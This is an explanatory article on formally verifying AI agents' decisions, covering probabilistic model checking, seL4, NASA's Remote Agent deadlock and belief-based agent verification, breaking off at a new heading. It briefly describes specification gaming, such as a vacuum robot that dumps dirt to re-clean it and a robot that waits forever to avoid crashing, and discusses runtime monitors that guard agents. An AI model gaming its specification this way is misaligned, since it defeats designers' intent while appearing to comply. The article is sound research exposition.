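# Formal verification of AI agents' choices in changing environments

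## What it means to prove something about an agent's choices

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system behaves as its designers require. A proof covers every input, or every sequence of events, that a mathematical model of the system allows, while a test shows how the system behaves on one input or in one situation. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) lists Intel, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that use such methods on their hardware and software.

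In AI research, an agent is a system that perceives its environment and acts in it (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*). Examples include a spacecraft controller and a language model that can send a company's email. Proving something about an agent's choices is harder than proving something about a sorting program, because whether a choice was acceptable depends on what the world does next. Braking thirty metres before a junction is fine on dry asphalt but may be fatal on ice, so any proof about that choice has to include some description of the road.

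### The claim

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, describe the usual procedure. A verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to be verified, and it returns yes or no. With a "no" it typically supplies a counterexample, which is a run of the system that breaks the property. For an agent, the claim behind a "yes" is

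A ∥ E ⊨ φ

where A is the agent, E the environment model and φ the specification. The sign ∥ means that agent and environment run together, each reacting to the other, and ⊨ means "satisfies". In words: the agent combined with the environment model satisfies the specification. The environment model is a mathematical description of how the world responds to the agent's actions, and the specification is a precise statement, usually in logic, of which behaviours are acceptable. Wing writes the same claim with other letters, and explains that engineers put E into the formula to make their assumptions about the environment explicit.

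The simplest environment models list what the environment may do, but not how likely each event is. According to *Pareto-Rational Verification* (2022), the classical approach uses a model that covers all possible behaviours of the environment, but in some settings a faithful and sufficiently precise model may be difficult or even impossible to provide. Allowing more behaviours than can really occur works well for a device driver, which interacts with the operating system through a known interface, but badly for a car in rush hour. Seshia and colleagues point out that nobody may be able to name all the relevant variables of city traffic, and that a model which lets other road users do almost anything will produce a great many reports of failures that could never happen.

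Adding probabilities to the model lets it distinguish likely outcomes from unlikely ones. A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and, for every state and action, the probability of each possible next state. Those probabilities depend only on the present state and the action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action from what it has observed. Once the policy is fixed, no choices remain, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain, a process that moves from state to state by chance alone. Events such as "the agent eventually crashes" then have a definite probability that can be calculated.

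As an example, a delivery robot can be in one of three states: on the road, at its goal, or crashed. On the road, it can *drive* or *wait*. Each step of driving brings it to the goal with probability 0.8, crashes it with probability 0.01, and leaves it where it was with probability 0.19. Waiting always leaves it where it was. The policy being checked is to drive at every step until the robot reaches its goal or crashes. The robot can always observe its state. If it could not, the model would be a partially observable MDP (POMDP), and the robot would have to act on a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the states it might be in.

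### A proof about a component

Much verification work aims to prove component properties, which are narrower than A ∥ E ⊨ φ. A component property concerns one part of the agent alone, such as the outputs of a neural network for given inputs. A closed-loop property concerns the agent and its environment as they interact over time. In Wing's example of a self-driving car, safety among roads, pedestrians and buildings is a property of the whole car, while the robustness of its vision network is a separate question with its own difficulties.

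The operating-system kernel seL4 shows how strong a proof about a component can be. A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the processor, so a single fault in it can do arbitrary damage. In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe a proof, finished in 2009, that the kernel's C code always follows a formal description of what the kernel should do. The system has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembler. The proof implies that the kernel never crashes and that every call to it returns. In the more than 15 years since, the seL4 project reports no functional correctness defects in the verified code, but small defects in every class of code that the proof leaves out. This is an excellent practical record for a proof, although the project reported it about its own work.

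If the delivery robot runs on seL4 and its navigation program orders full speed towards a pedestrian, the kernel correctly delivers that order to the motor driver, and every theorem about the kernel remains true. Klein and colleagues say plainly that people can still write bad applications and drivers on top of the kernel. The proof holds for whatever requests the programs make, so it doesn't show whether the programs should make them.

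Russell and colleagues consider the environment the most salient difference between verifying ordinary software and verifying AI systems. The correctness of ordinary software is defined relative to a fixed, known model of a machine, while AI systems, especially robots, operate in environments that their designers know only partially at best.

### Writing down what is acceptable

The specification needs a language that can express time, since "the robot has crashed" may be false now and true in a minute. Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about sequences of states. Its two basic operators are G ("always") and F ("eventually"). In PRISM, a program for checking probabilistic models, an A before a formula means that it must hold on all paths from a state, and an E means that it must hold on at least one (*Non-probabilistic Properties*, PRISM manual).

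A safety property requires that something bad never happens. For the robot:

A [ G ¬crashed ]

On every path, at every moment, the robot has not crashed. A liveness property requires that something good happens in the end:

A [ F goal ]

That a robot never crashes is a safety property, and that it eventually arrives on every path is a liveness property. A finite run that ends in a crash is enough to refute the safety property. To prove it, it is enough to find an invariant, which is a condition that holds at the start, that every step preserves, and that rules out a crash. A finite run in which the robot has not yet arrived doesn't refute the liveness property, because the robot might still arrive at the next step. The usual proof of liveness identifies a quantity that decreases as the system runs and cannot decrease forever.

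The robot satisfies neither formula. It can crash at any step, which rules out the safety property. The liveness property fails on every path with a crash, and also on the path where the robot drives for ever and never gets anywhere. That last path has probability zero, yet it is a path, and A means all of them. For an agent in an uncertain world such all-or-nothing requirements are often out of reach, and engineers turn to a bound on probability:

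P≤0.02 [ F crashed ]

PRISM's *The P operator* defines this formula as true in a state if the probability of the event in brackets, over the paths from that state, meets the bound. Here, that means the robot must have at most a 2% chance of ever crashing on its trip.

### How the proofs are made

Model checking algorithmically searches all behaviours of a model for one that violates the specification. The program builds every state the model can reach and follows every transition between them. To check a bound on the probability of an event, it sets up one equation per state, relating the event's probability from that state to its probabilities from the successor states, and solves the equations together. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, demonstrate this on a children's board game in which the players must gather all the fruit before a raven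 reaches the orchard. The game has about 22,500 states. Their program, Storm, finds that the best possible policy wins with probability 0.63, and can return that policy. The method needs no human insight once the model exists. However, it struggles with large models, because the number of states multiplies with each added variable. Thirty yes-or-no variables give more than a billion combinations.

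In theorem proving, a person works out a proof of the property, choosing for example which invariant to try, and a program called a proof assistant checks that each step follows logically from earlier ones. The method can handle infinitely many states, because a person can prove that each step the system takes preserves the invariant without checking every state individually. Klein and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove about 80 invariants on an intermediate, executable specification of seL4. They then carried these down to the C code by refinement, a proof that each behaviour of a more detailed description corresponds to one that the more abstract description permits. They describe the effort as significant.

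Reachable-set computation suits agents whose states are continuous quantities, such as position and speed. The reachable set contains all states a system can get into from given starting states. Suppose a vehicle starts between 0 and 1 metre from a marker and moves away from it at between 1 and 2 metres per second. After one second it is between 1 and 3 metres away, and after two seconds it is between 2 and 5 metres away. If the set never touches an obstacle, then no run of the model ends in a collision. Software usually can't compute the exact set for realistic motion, so it computes a larger set that contains it. This preserves soundness, the guarantee that whatever a method declares verified holds in the model. However, it can cause false alarms, when the enlarged set touches an obstacle that no actual run would hit.

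Runtime enforcement checks an agent's actions while it operates. A monitor compares each proposed action with the specification before the agent carries it out, and blocks or replaces any that would violate it. Engineers then have to verify only the monitor, not the agent, which is attractive when the agent is a large neural network. A monitor computed from an environment model to guard a learning agent is called a shield. Enforcement works only if an acceptable action is still available when the monitor intervenes, and checking this requires a model of what happens next. Seshia and colleagues also propose monitoring the assumptions about the environment. Designers look for conditions that guarantee the specification is met and that the system can check efficiently while it runs. A car could then detect when its guarantee of a minimum distance from other objects had lapsed. Seshia and colleagues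 had done this in simple cases and thought that practical use needed more research.

### The delivery robot in the rain

The robot is small enough to check by hand. Let x be the probability that it ever crashes, starting on the road. At the next step it either crashes, with probability 0.01, or stays put, with probability 0.19, and then faces the same risk x all over again. If it reaches the goal the danger is over. So

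x = 0.01 + 0.19x, which gives x = 0.01 / 0.81 ≈ 0.012

The crash risk is about 1.2%, below the 2% limit, so the claim A ∥ E ⊨ φ holds and the robot gets its certificate.

When it rains, the probability of a crash at each step rises to 0.03, the probability of reaching the goal is still 0.8, and the robot stays put with probability 0.17. The same reasoning gives x = 0.03 / 0.83, or about 3.6%, which is nearly twice the limit. The robot's program and policy have not changed. The old proof is still valid for a road on which the crash probability is 0.01, but it no longer applies to the road the robot is driving on.

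One remedy is to assume from the start that the exact probabilities are unknown. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) write in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that requiring precise probabilities is often prohibitive in practice, since engineers commonly estimate them from data. An interval model is an MDP in which each probability is known only to lie within a range, and a guarantee must hold for the worst values in those ranges. One can picture the calculation as a game in which an opponent chooses the probabilities within those ranges that harm the agent most.

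Let the robot's crash probability c lie anywhere between 0.01 and 0.03, with the goal probability at 0.8 and the remainder, 0.2 − c, for staying put. The worst-case risk then satisfies

x = max over c of [ c + (0.2 − c)x ] = max over c of [ 0.2x + c(1 − x) ]

Since x is below 1, the expression grows with c and reaches its maximum at c = 0.03. The worst-case risk is 3.6%, which exceeds the 2% bound, so the verifier would have denied certification before the robot left the depot.

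The interval also covers rain that starts and stops during a trip. The calculation shows that the worst value of c is the same at every step, so changing weather can do no more harm than the worst constant weather. Suilen and colleagues give the general result for reward maximization, which is that fixed and changing probabilities lead to the same worst-case value in models where the ranges for different states and actions are independent. A proof can therefore hold under this kind of change without anyone predicting when it will come.

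An interval covers only the conditions someone thought to include. On ice, with a crash probability of 0.05, the risk would be 5.9% and the guarantee would not apply. Widening an interval also weakens what can be guaranteed. When Volk and colleagues replaced the exact probability of 1/6 for each face of the die in their board game with a range from 5/36 to 7/36, the best winning probability that a player could guarantee fell from 0.63 to 0.43. In the robot's case, the refusal also applies on dry days, when the true risk is 1.2% and the robot could safely work. The designers could instead compute the largest crash probability compatible with the limit, about 0.016 per step, and certify the robot on condition that the road is no worse than that. A condition that the world must meet for the proved property to apply is called an environment assumption, and a person or sensor must check whether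 it holds on a given day.

### True proofs that mislead

Russell and colleagues give the general form of a verification theorem for an agent as "If environment satisfies assumptions φ then behavior satisfies requirements ψ." (Their φ stands for the assumptions, while the formulas above use it for the specification.) In the example of the robot in the rain, the environment model was wrong, so the environment did not satisfy the assumptions and the theorem, though still true, no longer applied.

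The requirements can also be wrong. Russell and colleagues separate verification, "Did I build the system right?", from validity, "Did I build the right system?" Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner instructed to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again, which meets the requirement perfectly. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is. The delivery robot's specification has a similar flaw. A policy that always waits has a crash risk of zero in any weather, so it satisfies P≤0.02 [ F crashed ] without delivering anything. To exclude that policy, the designers need a second requirement, such as reaching the goal with probability at least 0.98. Driving on the dry road meets both requirements, with a 98.8% probability of reaching the goal.

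No proof can establish whether the list of requirements is now complete. Russell and colleagues observe that "beneficial" and "desirable" have no separate formal definition to check a specification against. Wing notes that verification has to assume that both the environment model and the property are correct, although attempting a proof may lead people to revise either. Counterexamples help, but a person has to recognize the problem in them. A designer who sees the vacuum cleaner's optimal policy written out will probably notice what it does with the dirt.

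A proof can also use the right environment and requirements but rely on a model that doesn't match the running machine. Most of the conditions in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* concern this match. The hardware must work as the formal model predicts, the hand-written assembly code must be correct, and no device with direct access to memory may overwrite the kernel. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory, the proof no longer applies. The small defects that the project found also concerned this match, and were in boot code and in assumptions about hardware and compilers.

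An agent has more of these links than a kernel does. In the proof, the delivery robot's policy takes the true state of the road as its input. The actual robot's policy takes an estimate of that state from a camera and a recognition program, and its output goes to motors that respond after a delay. If the camera fails to detect a cyclist in the lane, the robot can follow the verified policy exactly and still hit the cyclist.

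## NASA's Remote Agent: checking a spacecraft agent before and after flight

In May 1999 a program called Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1, a NASA probe for testing new technologies. It was the first artificial intelligence software to control an operational spacecraft. Two years earlier, a group at NASA's Ames Research Center had checked part of the program with a model checker, so their findings can be compared with what happened in flight.

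Ground controllers normally send a spacecraft a detailed list of commands with a time for each. Remote Agent accepted goals instead and worked out the commands on board. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) lists the two goals for the flight: spend an hour a day determining the probe's orbit, and run its ion engine for at most 12 hours.

Remote Agent had three main programs. The planner turned goals into a schedule of tasks. For example, the probe needed pictures of asteroids to determine its orbit, so the planner scheduled a photography task and, if the camera was pointing elsewhere, a turn before it. The executive carried out the plan by breaking each task into single commands and checking, for instance, that the camera stayed on. The third program, Livingstone, compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft's components to work out what had failed,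 and suggested repairs.

### The executive's lock table

The executive runs several tasks at once, and they can conflict, as when one tries to turn the camera on while another tries to turn it off. Each task therefore has to lock the condition it needs, such as "camera on", in a shared lock table before bringing it about. A fault on board can still undo a locked condition, so a background program called a daemon compares the lock table with a database of the conditions that currently hold. If a condition that a task had locked and achieved no longer holds, the daemon interrupts the tasks that depend on it.

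In April and May 1997 the Ames group modelled this mechanism for SPIN, a model checker for programs in which several processes run at once. In *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, Havelund, Lowry and colleagues describe how they reduced about 3,000 lines of the executive's Lisp code to a 500-line model by hand. They kept the operations on the lock table, dropped most other details, and limited the number of tasks and conditions. The environment had a small part in the model, where it could make a locked condition fail and signal the change while the processes were running. SPIN then searched every possible order of steps by the processes and the environment, regardless of how likely each order was.

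The group checked two properties. The first was that a task releases all its locks before it ends, which they expressed as a check at the end of each task's code. The second was that if a locked condition breaks, every task relying on it eventually gets the message and stops. In temporal logic, with → for "implies":

G (broken → F informed)

The formula requires that whenever a locked condition is broken, the dependent tasks are informed at that moment or later. This is a liveness property, and the operator F ("eventually") sets no deadline. An executive that took a week to inform the tasks would satisfy the formula, even though the spacecraft might be lost in that time.

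### A signal that arrives too early

The daemon compares the lock table with the database, repairs any inconsistency, and then checks counters that increase by one whenever the table or the database changes. If the counters have changed since its last check, it repeats these steps. Otherwise it sleeps until the next change sends a signal to wake it. The counters let the daemon detect changes that occur while it is busy.

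SPIN produced a run in which this precaution fails:

1. The daemon checks the lock table and finds everything consistent.
2. It compares the counters, finds no new events, and takes the branch of the program that leads to sleep.
3. Before it is asleep, a locked condition fails. The database counter goes up and the signal goes out, but no process is waiting for it yet.
4. The daemon goes to sleep and waits for a signal that has already passed.

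The counter now records the change, but the daemon won't check it until another event wakes it. If no other event comes, the dependent tasks keep running forever with a broken condition, which violates the formula. Havelund and colleagues suggested putting the test and the wait inside a critical section, where the scheduler cannot switch to another process.

The search exposed five errors in all. Three, including this one, violated the second property. A fourth violated the first property because the daemon could interrupt a task just as it was releasing a lock, and the task would then end with the lock still in place. The programmers had protected all the code except the release against such interruptions. The fifth error only made some code run twice.

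Each search covered between 3,000 and 200,000 states and took at most 20 seconds. Building the model took about 12 person-weeks, and verification took about one more week. The executive's programmers said that testing would probably not have found the errors.

### The failure in flight

Remote Agent's formal qualification used conventional tests, and a single command, from the ground or from the probe's own fault protection, could switch the agent off. NASA did not rely on model checking to protect the mission.

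On 17 May 1999, at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time, the probe confirmed that the agent was in control. According to Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, the agent made a plan, replanned after a simulated fault in the camera switch, photographed asteroids and started the ion engine. At about seven the next morning, the team noticed that the agent had not ordered the engine to stop. Its executive was stuck, but the rest of the agent and the spacecraft were healthy. The team used low-level commands to gather information, then ended the experiment after it had achieved about 70% of its objectives.

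By late afternoon they had traced the problem to a missing critical section in the code that carries out plans. An event had arrived after a task checked the counter for new events but before the task went to sleep, so the task missed it. SPIN had found the same error in a different part of the executive, the daemon. The consequences were worse here because the process that should have sent the next signal was waiting for a signal from the sleeping task. The two were in a deadlock, with neither able to wake the other.

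More than 300 hours of system-level testing had not produced this deadlock. It depends on the order in which the scheduler runs the tasks, which the testers didn't control and which can vary with the operating system and whatever else is running. Repeating a test with identical inputs may therefore give a different result. A model checker systematically tries every possible order.

The 1997 search did not cover the faulty code, because the programmers wrote that part after the search had ended. The group was also only evaluating the technique, and had neither the task nor the resources to verify the whole executive. Still, the earlier work could have warned the programmers about the pattern.

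The team quickly wrote a patch, but the Deep Space 1 project decided not to send it because it had not been tested enough and the deadlock seemed very unlikely to recur in the short time left. Instead, on Friday 21 May the agent ran a new six-hour scenario with the error still in place and a contingency procedure ready. The deadlock did not recur, and the agent met its remaining objectives.

Also that day, supporting software failed to confirm a change in the ion engine's state, and the agent correctly stopped the engine's start-up sequence. After that, the agent's internal record of the spacecraft no longer matched its actual state. A proof that the executive was free of deadlocks would not have prevented this mismatch, which Nayak and colleagues report turned out to be harmless.

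### A weekend with Java PathFinder

Most of the work in 1997 had gone into writing the model, so the Ames group built Java PathFinder, a program that translates Java code into SPIN's input language. Other researchers later built on it to make tools for checking agent programs.

After the failure, the flight team gave the group the executive's source code and challenged them to find the error. The group knew only that it involved communication between a planner process and an executive process. On Friday afternoon, some members read through the code and extracted about 700 suspicious lines. They passed these lines to the others, who wrote a small Java model of them without being told where the first readers thought the error was. On Sunday morning, Java PathFinder and SPIN reported the deadlock.

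The work went quickly, but members of both teams had recognised the pattern from 1997, which Havelund and colleagues say helped greatly to narrow the search. The weekend's work is therefore good evidence that a model checker can quickly confirm a suspicion about a short piece of code, but weaker evidence that it could have found the error in the full executive without that suspicion.

### Errors that a hand-made model can hide

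Every error that SPIN found in the 1997 model was also an error in the Lisp code. However, Havelund and colleagues had no proof that their simplifications preserved every error in the code, and they acknowledge that omitting details may have removed some. Pecheur, in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA*, adds that a property may hold for four components but fail for five. He notes that people sometimes call model checking a falsification method because a reported error can be traced back to the design, while a search that finds no errors leaves some doubt.

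For example, the event counters in the real program can grow without limit, which would give SPIN infinitely many states to search. In the weekend model, the group therefore made them count 0, 1, 2 and then return to 0. With such a counter, three events in a row look the same as none. The shortcut did no harm in this case, but nobody had proved that it was safe.

The group later developed a tool that replaces the counters more carefully. The simplified program stores only whether the two counters are equal, not their values. If they were equal and one goes up, they are no longer equal. If they were unequal, they may now match, so the model checker has to try both possibilities unless other stored facts rule one out. Like an enlarged reachable set, the simplified program is sound but can cause false alarms. A person still has to choose which facts to store, and a poor choice gives a model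 too rough to prove anything useful.

Like the proof of seL4, even a proof of both 1997 properties would have covered only the software that carries out choices. The executive could have turned the probe towards the wrong asteroid without violating either property. Whether the agent chose well depended on Livingstone's diagnoses and the planner's schedules, and both relied on models that engineers had written.

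### Checking the diagnosis models

Livingstone's model lists the normal and faulty modes of each component. A valve, for example, can be open, closed, stuck open or stuck closed. When it is closed, the flow is zero, and an "open" command moves it from closed to open. Any component can also enter a faulty mode at any step. Pecheur and Simmons's *From Livingstone to SMV* presents a program that automatically translates these models for the model checker SMV. SMV represents whole sets of states by logical formulas instead of listing the states one by one.

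They checked whether the rules for changing modes were consistent and complete. If the conditions of two rules hold at once, the model can require a valve to be in two modes at the next step. If no condition holds, the model doesn't determine what happens next. They also checked that each mode could be reached. The translator revealed several minor errors in the Deep Space 1 models, which engineers had already tested extensively. It also handled a model of a plant for making rocket propellant on Mars, with 10⁵⁰ states, in less than a minute. The number of states makes this model look harder to check than it is, because every state lies within three steps of the start.

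These checks can show that the sensors don't supply enough information to identify a fault, but not that Livingstone will identify the fault when they do. Pecheur explains that programs that reason over such models use shortcuts to keep the search manageable, and may miss an answer that exists. A correct model and a sound reasoning program therefore don't guarantee that the agent will find the right diagnosis, or a plan.

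### Testing the planner

Remote Agent's planner could fail by producing an incorrect plan or by finding none in the time allowed. Smith, Feather and Muscettola write in *Challenges and Methods in Testing the Remote Agent Planner* (2000) that ideally they would have proved that the planner's model of the spacecraft implies the requirements on its plans. They judged this "almost certainly undecidable in general", meaning that no algorithm could settle every case, so they tested the planner instead. Spacecraft engineers reviewed the requirements in English, and a program checked each plan against a version of them in formal logic. There were billions of possible inputs, and running and analysing 289 cases took six work-weeks.

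Some of the gaps came from wrong assumptions about the spacecraft, such as that a turn would take at most 20 minutes. Nayak and colleagues report that real turns could take over an hour. Another problem appeared only with particular combinations of the engine's start-up time, the time left until the probe's next photography session, and the time the probe took to turn. The test suite covered pairs of values, so it could not reliably catch this problem.

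Shortly before the flight, the engineers redesigned the scenario to avoid the harmful combinations. They also identified 25 moments when the structure of the plan would change, and ran 88 tests at, near or between them. Their analysis indicated that the planner would fail to find a plan at only about 0.5% of possible start times, and they prepared a procedure in case it did. The planner showed no faults in flight, but Smith and colleagues say they had no objective measure of its reliability.

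Model checking did reach small planning models. In an early experiment that Pecheur describes, researchers translated a model for a simple robot by hand and found several flaws that testing had missed. Khatib, Muscettola and Havelund, in *Verification of plan models using UPPAAL*, then gave an algorithm for translating models with time limits. Their example is a rover that has to drive to a rock and pick it up. The property they checked was

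E [ F rock_with_rover ]

which requires only that at least one possible run ends with the rover holding the rock. They found complete planning models "much too complex" for a full translation.

A plan that works on one run may still fail if the hardware or the surroundings behave differently. *Platform-Aware Mission Planning* (2025) therefore requires a single plan that is safe on every run allowed by a detailed model of the platform and its environment. In one of its two methods, a planner and a verification program work in a loop. Both methods are proven sound and complete, meaning that any plan they return is safe in the model and that they find a safe plan if the model allows one.

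## Belief-based agents: proving what an agent will choose given what it believes

The searches of Remote Agent's executive covered how it carried out a plan, but not whether it had chosen well. A verifier can examine choices more directly if the agent's program records the reasons for them. Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, computer scientists at the University of Liverpool, worked with several colleagues to develop a method for verifying such agents.

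These agents follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. Beliefs are statements the agent holds true about itself and its surroundings, such as "the human is in this square", and they may be incomplete or wrong. They are not belief states in the POMDP sense. Desires are the agent's long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. The programmer also writes plans, which specify what the agent does about a goal when it holds certain beliefs.

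Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, describe a robot that lifts rubble off people after an earthquake. One of its plans, in an agent language named Gwendolen, reads:

`+!free(human) : {B human(X,Y), B at(X,Y), ~B clear} ← lift(rubble)`

The part before the colon is the trigger, here the goal of freeing the human. The braces contain conditions on the robot's beliefs, with B for "believes" and ~ for "not". The robot lifts rubble if it believes that the human is at position (X,Y), believes that it is at the same position, and does not believe that the rubble is clear. It keeps the goal until it believes that the human is free, so it goes through its plans again after each lift.

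The plan leaves the movement of the arm to an ordinary control system. Another program turns measurements into statements, for example a drop in fuel pressure into "this thruster is broken". The agent therefore makes its choices in a limited number of distinct situations, which suits model checking.

### From facts to beliefs

An ordinary safety property has the form G ¬bad, meaning that something bad never happens. Dennis and colleagues replace it with

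G B ¬bad

which means that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening. In the same way, F good becomes F B good. They want to show that the agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe, and they state plainly that such guarantees concern the system's decisions and not its external effects.

Proving what an agent will choose given its beliefs is much easier than proving that nothing bad will happen. Outcomes depend on the whole world, but a program can read an agent's beliefs from its memory, so the verifier doesn't need a detailed model of the world. The verifier also has a finite number of cases to search, because the agent has a limited number of possible beliefs, while a vehicle has infinitely many possible positions and speeds.

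Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, add an argument about how people judge decision-makers. We consider a pilot to have acted safely if she took account of the information she had and competently chose the safest option. Safety arguments for aircraft usually assume that pilots will do this and look no further, whereas a verifier can examine an agent's choices in detail. For an unmanned aircraft, they translated three of the British "Rules of the Air" into properties such as

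G (B approaching → B direction_right)

The formula states that whenever the agent believes an object is approaching head-on, it believes that its own direction is to the right. Both sides of the formula are beliefs, so it would remain true even if the rudder jammed, as long as the agent still believed it was turning right.

Dennis and colleagues paraphrase the central formula as "the agent never believes that something bad happens", which is a weaker condition than the formula itself. An agent with no belief about whether a cyclist is in danger meets the weaker condition but not the formula. Under the weaker condition, designers could make an agent easier to certify by removing its rules for recognising danger. Many of the properties that the group checked avoid this problem because they require a positive belief, for instance that a car accelerates only if its agent believes this is safe.

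Sometimes every option is bad, and the specification has to rank them. Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues (2017), in *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle*, verified a Gwendolen taxi agent for unavoidable crashes. The agent chooses a direction where the obstacle would cause only low damage if there is one, and otherwise prefers moderate damage to high. It moved on a grid with stationary obstacles and received the damage level of each from the environment.

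### Every run of the actual program

Gwendolen programs run on top of Java, so the Liverpool group could extend Java PathFinder, the model checker from NASA's Ames group. The later version of Java PathFinder does not use SPIN. It runs the Java program itself on a special virtual machine, which can return to an earlier choice and try the other options. The extension, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), can also inspect the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions. *Model Checking AORTA* (2015) explains that AJPF turns the property into an automaton, a simple machine that follows the sequence of states and detects violations. AJPF combines this automaton with the program's states as the program runs, and it recognises states it has already visited. It checks the code that the agent will use in operation, so nobody has to write a model of that code by hand, whereas the Ames group did write one for Remote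 Agent.

The program still needs input, so the verifiers first read its code to find out which perceptions the agent can receive. A substitute environment then supplies these at random, and AJPF follows every possible outcome of each random choice. Ten yes-or-no perceptions give over a million possible sequences after two changes. Some combinations look absurd, such as a driver braking and accelerating at once, but Dennis and colleagues point out that a faulty sensor could report them.

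This substitute is still an environment model, although a very permissive one. To limit the search, Dennis and colleagues assumed that reasoning takes no time, so perceptions change only when the agent acts. The search therefore leaves out cases where perceptions change while the agent is deliberating. An event with similar timing caused Remote Agent's deadlock.

### A satellite in formation

A satellite in low Earth orbit can communicate with a given ground station for only 5 to 15 minutes per pass, so it has to make many decisions on its own. In one scenario, Dennis and colleagues wrote agents for satellites that had to move into formation positions, such as the middle of a line. Each satellite had thrusters on its x, y and z axes, and each thruster had two fuel lines so that the agent could switch if one burst. The team had already tested the software in simulation, where a "gremlin" program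 inserted faults, and on physical models in a laboratory.

The first check left out thruster failures and messages from other satellites. The agent could receive two perceptions: that it was close to the middle position, and that a plan for getting there was available. After any action, each perception might or might not arrive. In such an environment nobody can prove that the satellite reaches its position, since the plan may never come. The team therefore wrote two hypotheses into the property itself:

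- planning succeeds: G (request_plan → F B have_plan)
- execution succeeds: G (execute_plan → F B in_position)

With ∧ for "and", the property was

planning succeeds ∧ execution succeeds → F B maintaining_position

AJPF proved this in 10 seconds on a laptop, with 33 states. If engineers can show separately that the planning and control software meets the two hypotheses, it follows that the agent will eventually believe it is holding its position. The conclusion is still only a belief. One more hypothesis turns it into a fact:

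B maintaining_position → in_position

If the sensors satisfy this, the satellite actually reaches its place. The last steps use only logic, so a person or a theorem prover can do them without searching the program again. Every assumption also appears in the theorem, where a reader can question it, instead of being hidden in the code of a world model.

Allowing for failures made the search much larger. When any of the three thrusters could break, AJPF needed 16,609 states and almost 79 minutes to prove that, if planning succeeds, the agent eventually believes either that it is maintaining its position or that it has a broken thruster. To prove that the satellite copes with a break, the team assumed that switching fuel lines repairs the thruster and that breaks never force the agent to abort. They could check this only for the x thruster, which took 2,890 states and just over seven minutes.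 Including the other two thrusters made the automaton too large to build in reasonable time, so the proof does not cover their failures.

The work also exposed errors that simulation and testing had missed. For example, a thruster could report a fault again after the agent had repaired it, or news of a fault could arrive after the agent had aborted the manoeuvre. The programmers added plans for these cases.

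Another of the group's examples shows how stating assumptions explicitly can expose a proof's dependence on an unchanging world. A robot searches a grid of nine squares for a buried human. AJPF proved that if the robot never believes it sees the human, it will eventually believe it has visited every square. Dennis and colleagues then assumed that the robot sees the human exactly when both are in the same square, that it always knows which square it is in, and that the human stays put. From these assumptions, they proved that the robot eventually finds the human. If the human can move, the proof fails because the two might keep missing each other.

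### A false belief on the motorway

The group's third scenario was a car with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. AJPF proved that

G (accelerate → B safe)

A following distance is safe if the rear car can stop without hitting the car ahead, even if the car ahead brakes as hard as possible. Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second. The front car can brake at 9 m/s², while the rear car is only guaranteed to brake at 5 m/s². The front car then stops in 30²/(2 × 9) = 50 metres and the rear car in 30²/(2 × 5) = 90 metres, so the gap must exceed 40 metres, plus a margin for reaction time.

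Suppose the true gap is 20 metres but a faulty sensor reports 60. The agent believes the distance is safe and accelerates. If the car in front then brakes hard, the cars collide even though the verified property held throughout. Fisher and colleagues would call this agent "innocent" because it did not know about the danger, a distinction that may matter to an accident inquiry but doesn't protect the passengers.

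The group's answer is to verify the agent, the sensors and the control system separately and then combine the results. In assume-guarantee reasoning, one proves that a component delivers its guarantee as long as the other components and the environment meet certain assumptions, and then establishes those assumptions by other means. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) organises a whole robot this way, with a contract for each part, and uses AJPF for the part that makes the high-level decisions. For the car, the argument has three premises:

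1. The agent accelerates only if it believes the distance is safe.
2. The agent believes the distance is safe only if it is.
3. A car that follows the safe-distance rule never hits the car ahead.

AJPF proves the first premise. Loos and colleagues had already proved the third with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. However, their rule also requires a moving car to brake whenever the distance is not safe. A car that held its speed while too close would satisfy the property that AJPF proved but break this rule. The agent has a plan to brake when it stops believing that the distance is safe, but a complete argument would also need a proof of that behaviour.

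The second premise is harder to establish. Dennis and colleagues assume that the car calculates "safe" correctly, and they concede that manufacturers can probably never guarantee correct sensor data. They would like to prove probabilistic theorems instead, for example that if the data are right 98% of the time, the agent rarely believes it has reached a bad state. Assume-guarantee reasoning works well where engineers can analyse the other component mathematically, as with a feedback controller. It is weakest for perception on an open road, where nobody can list the conditions in which a sensor will be wrong.

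Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, observe that nobody can establish assumptions about an environment until it is fixed. They propose monitoring the assumptions after deployment and verifying the monitor too, because the software that delivers the input may reformat it. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (2016) also monitors design-time assumptions, and reports that the system stayed safe in a wider range of conditions than those assumptions covered.

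However, a monitor that used the same distance sensor as the cruise control would also read 60 metres and raise no alarm. In *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information*, Ferrando and Malvone (2024) drop the usual assumption that a monitor observes everything correctly, and extend monitoring to robots whose sensors may be faulty.

### Joining a platoon

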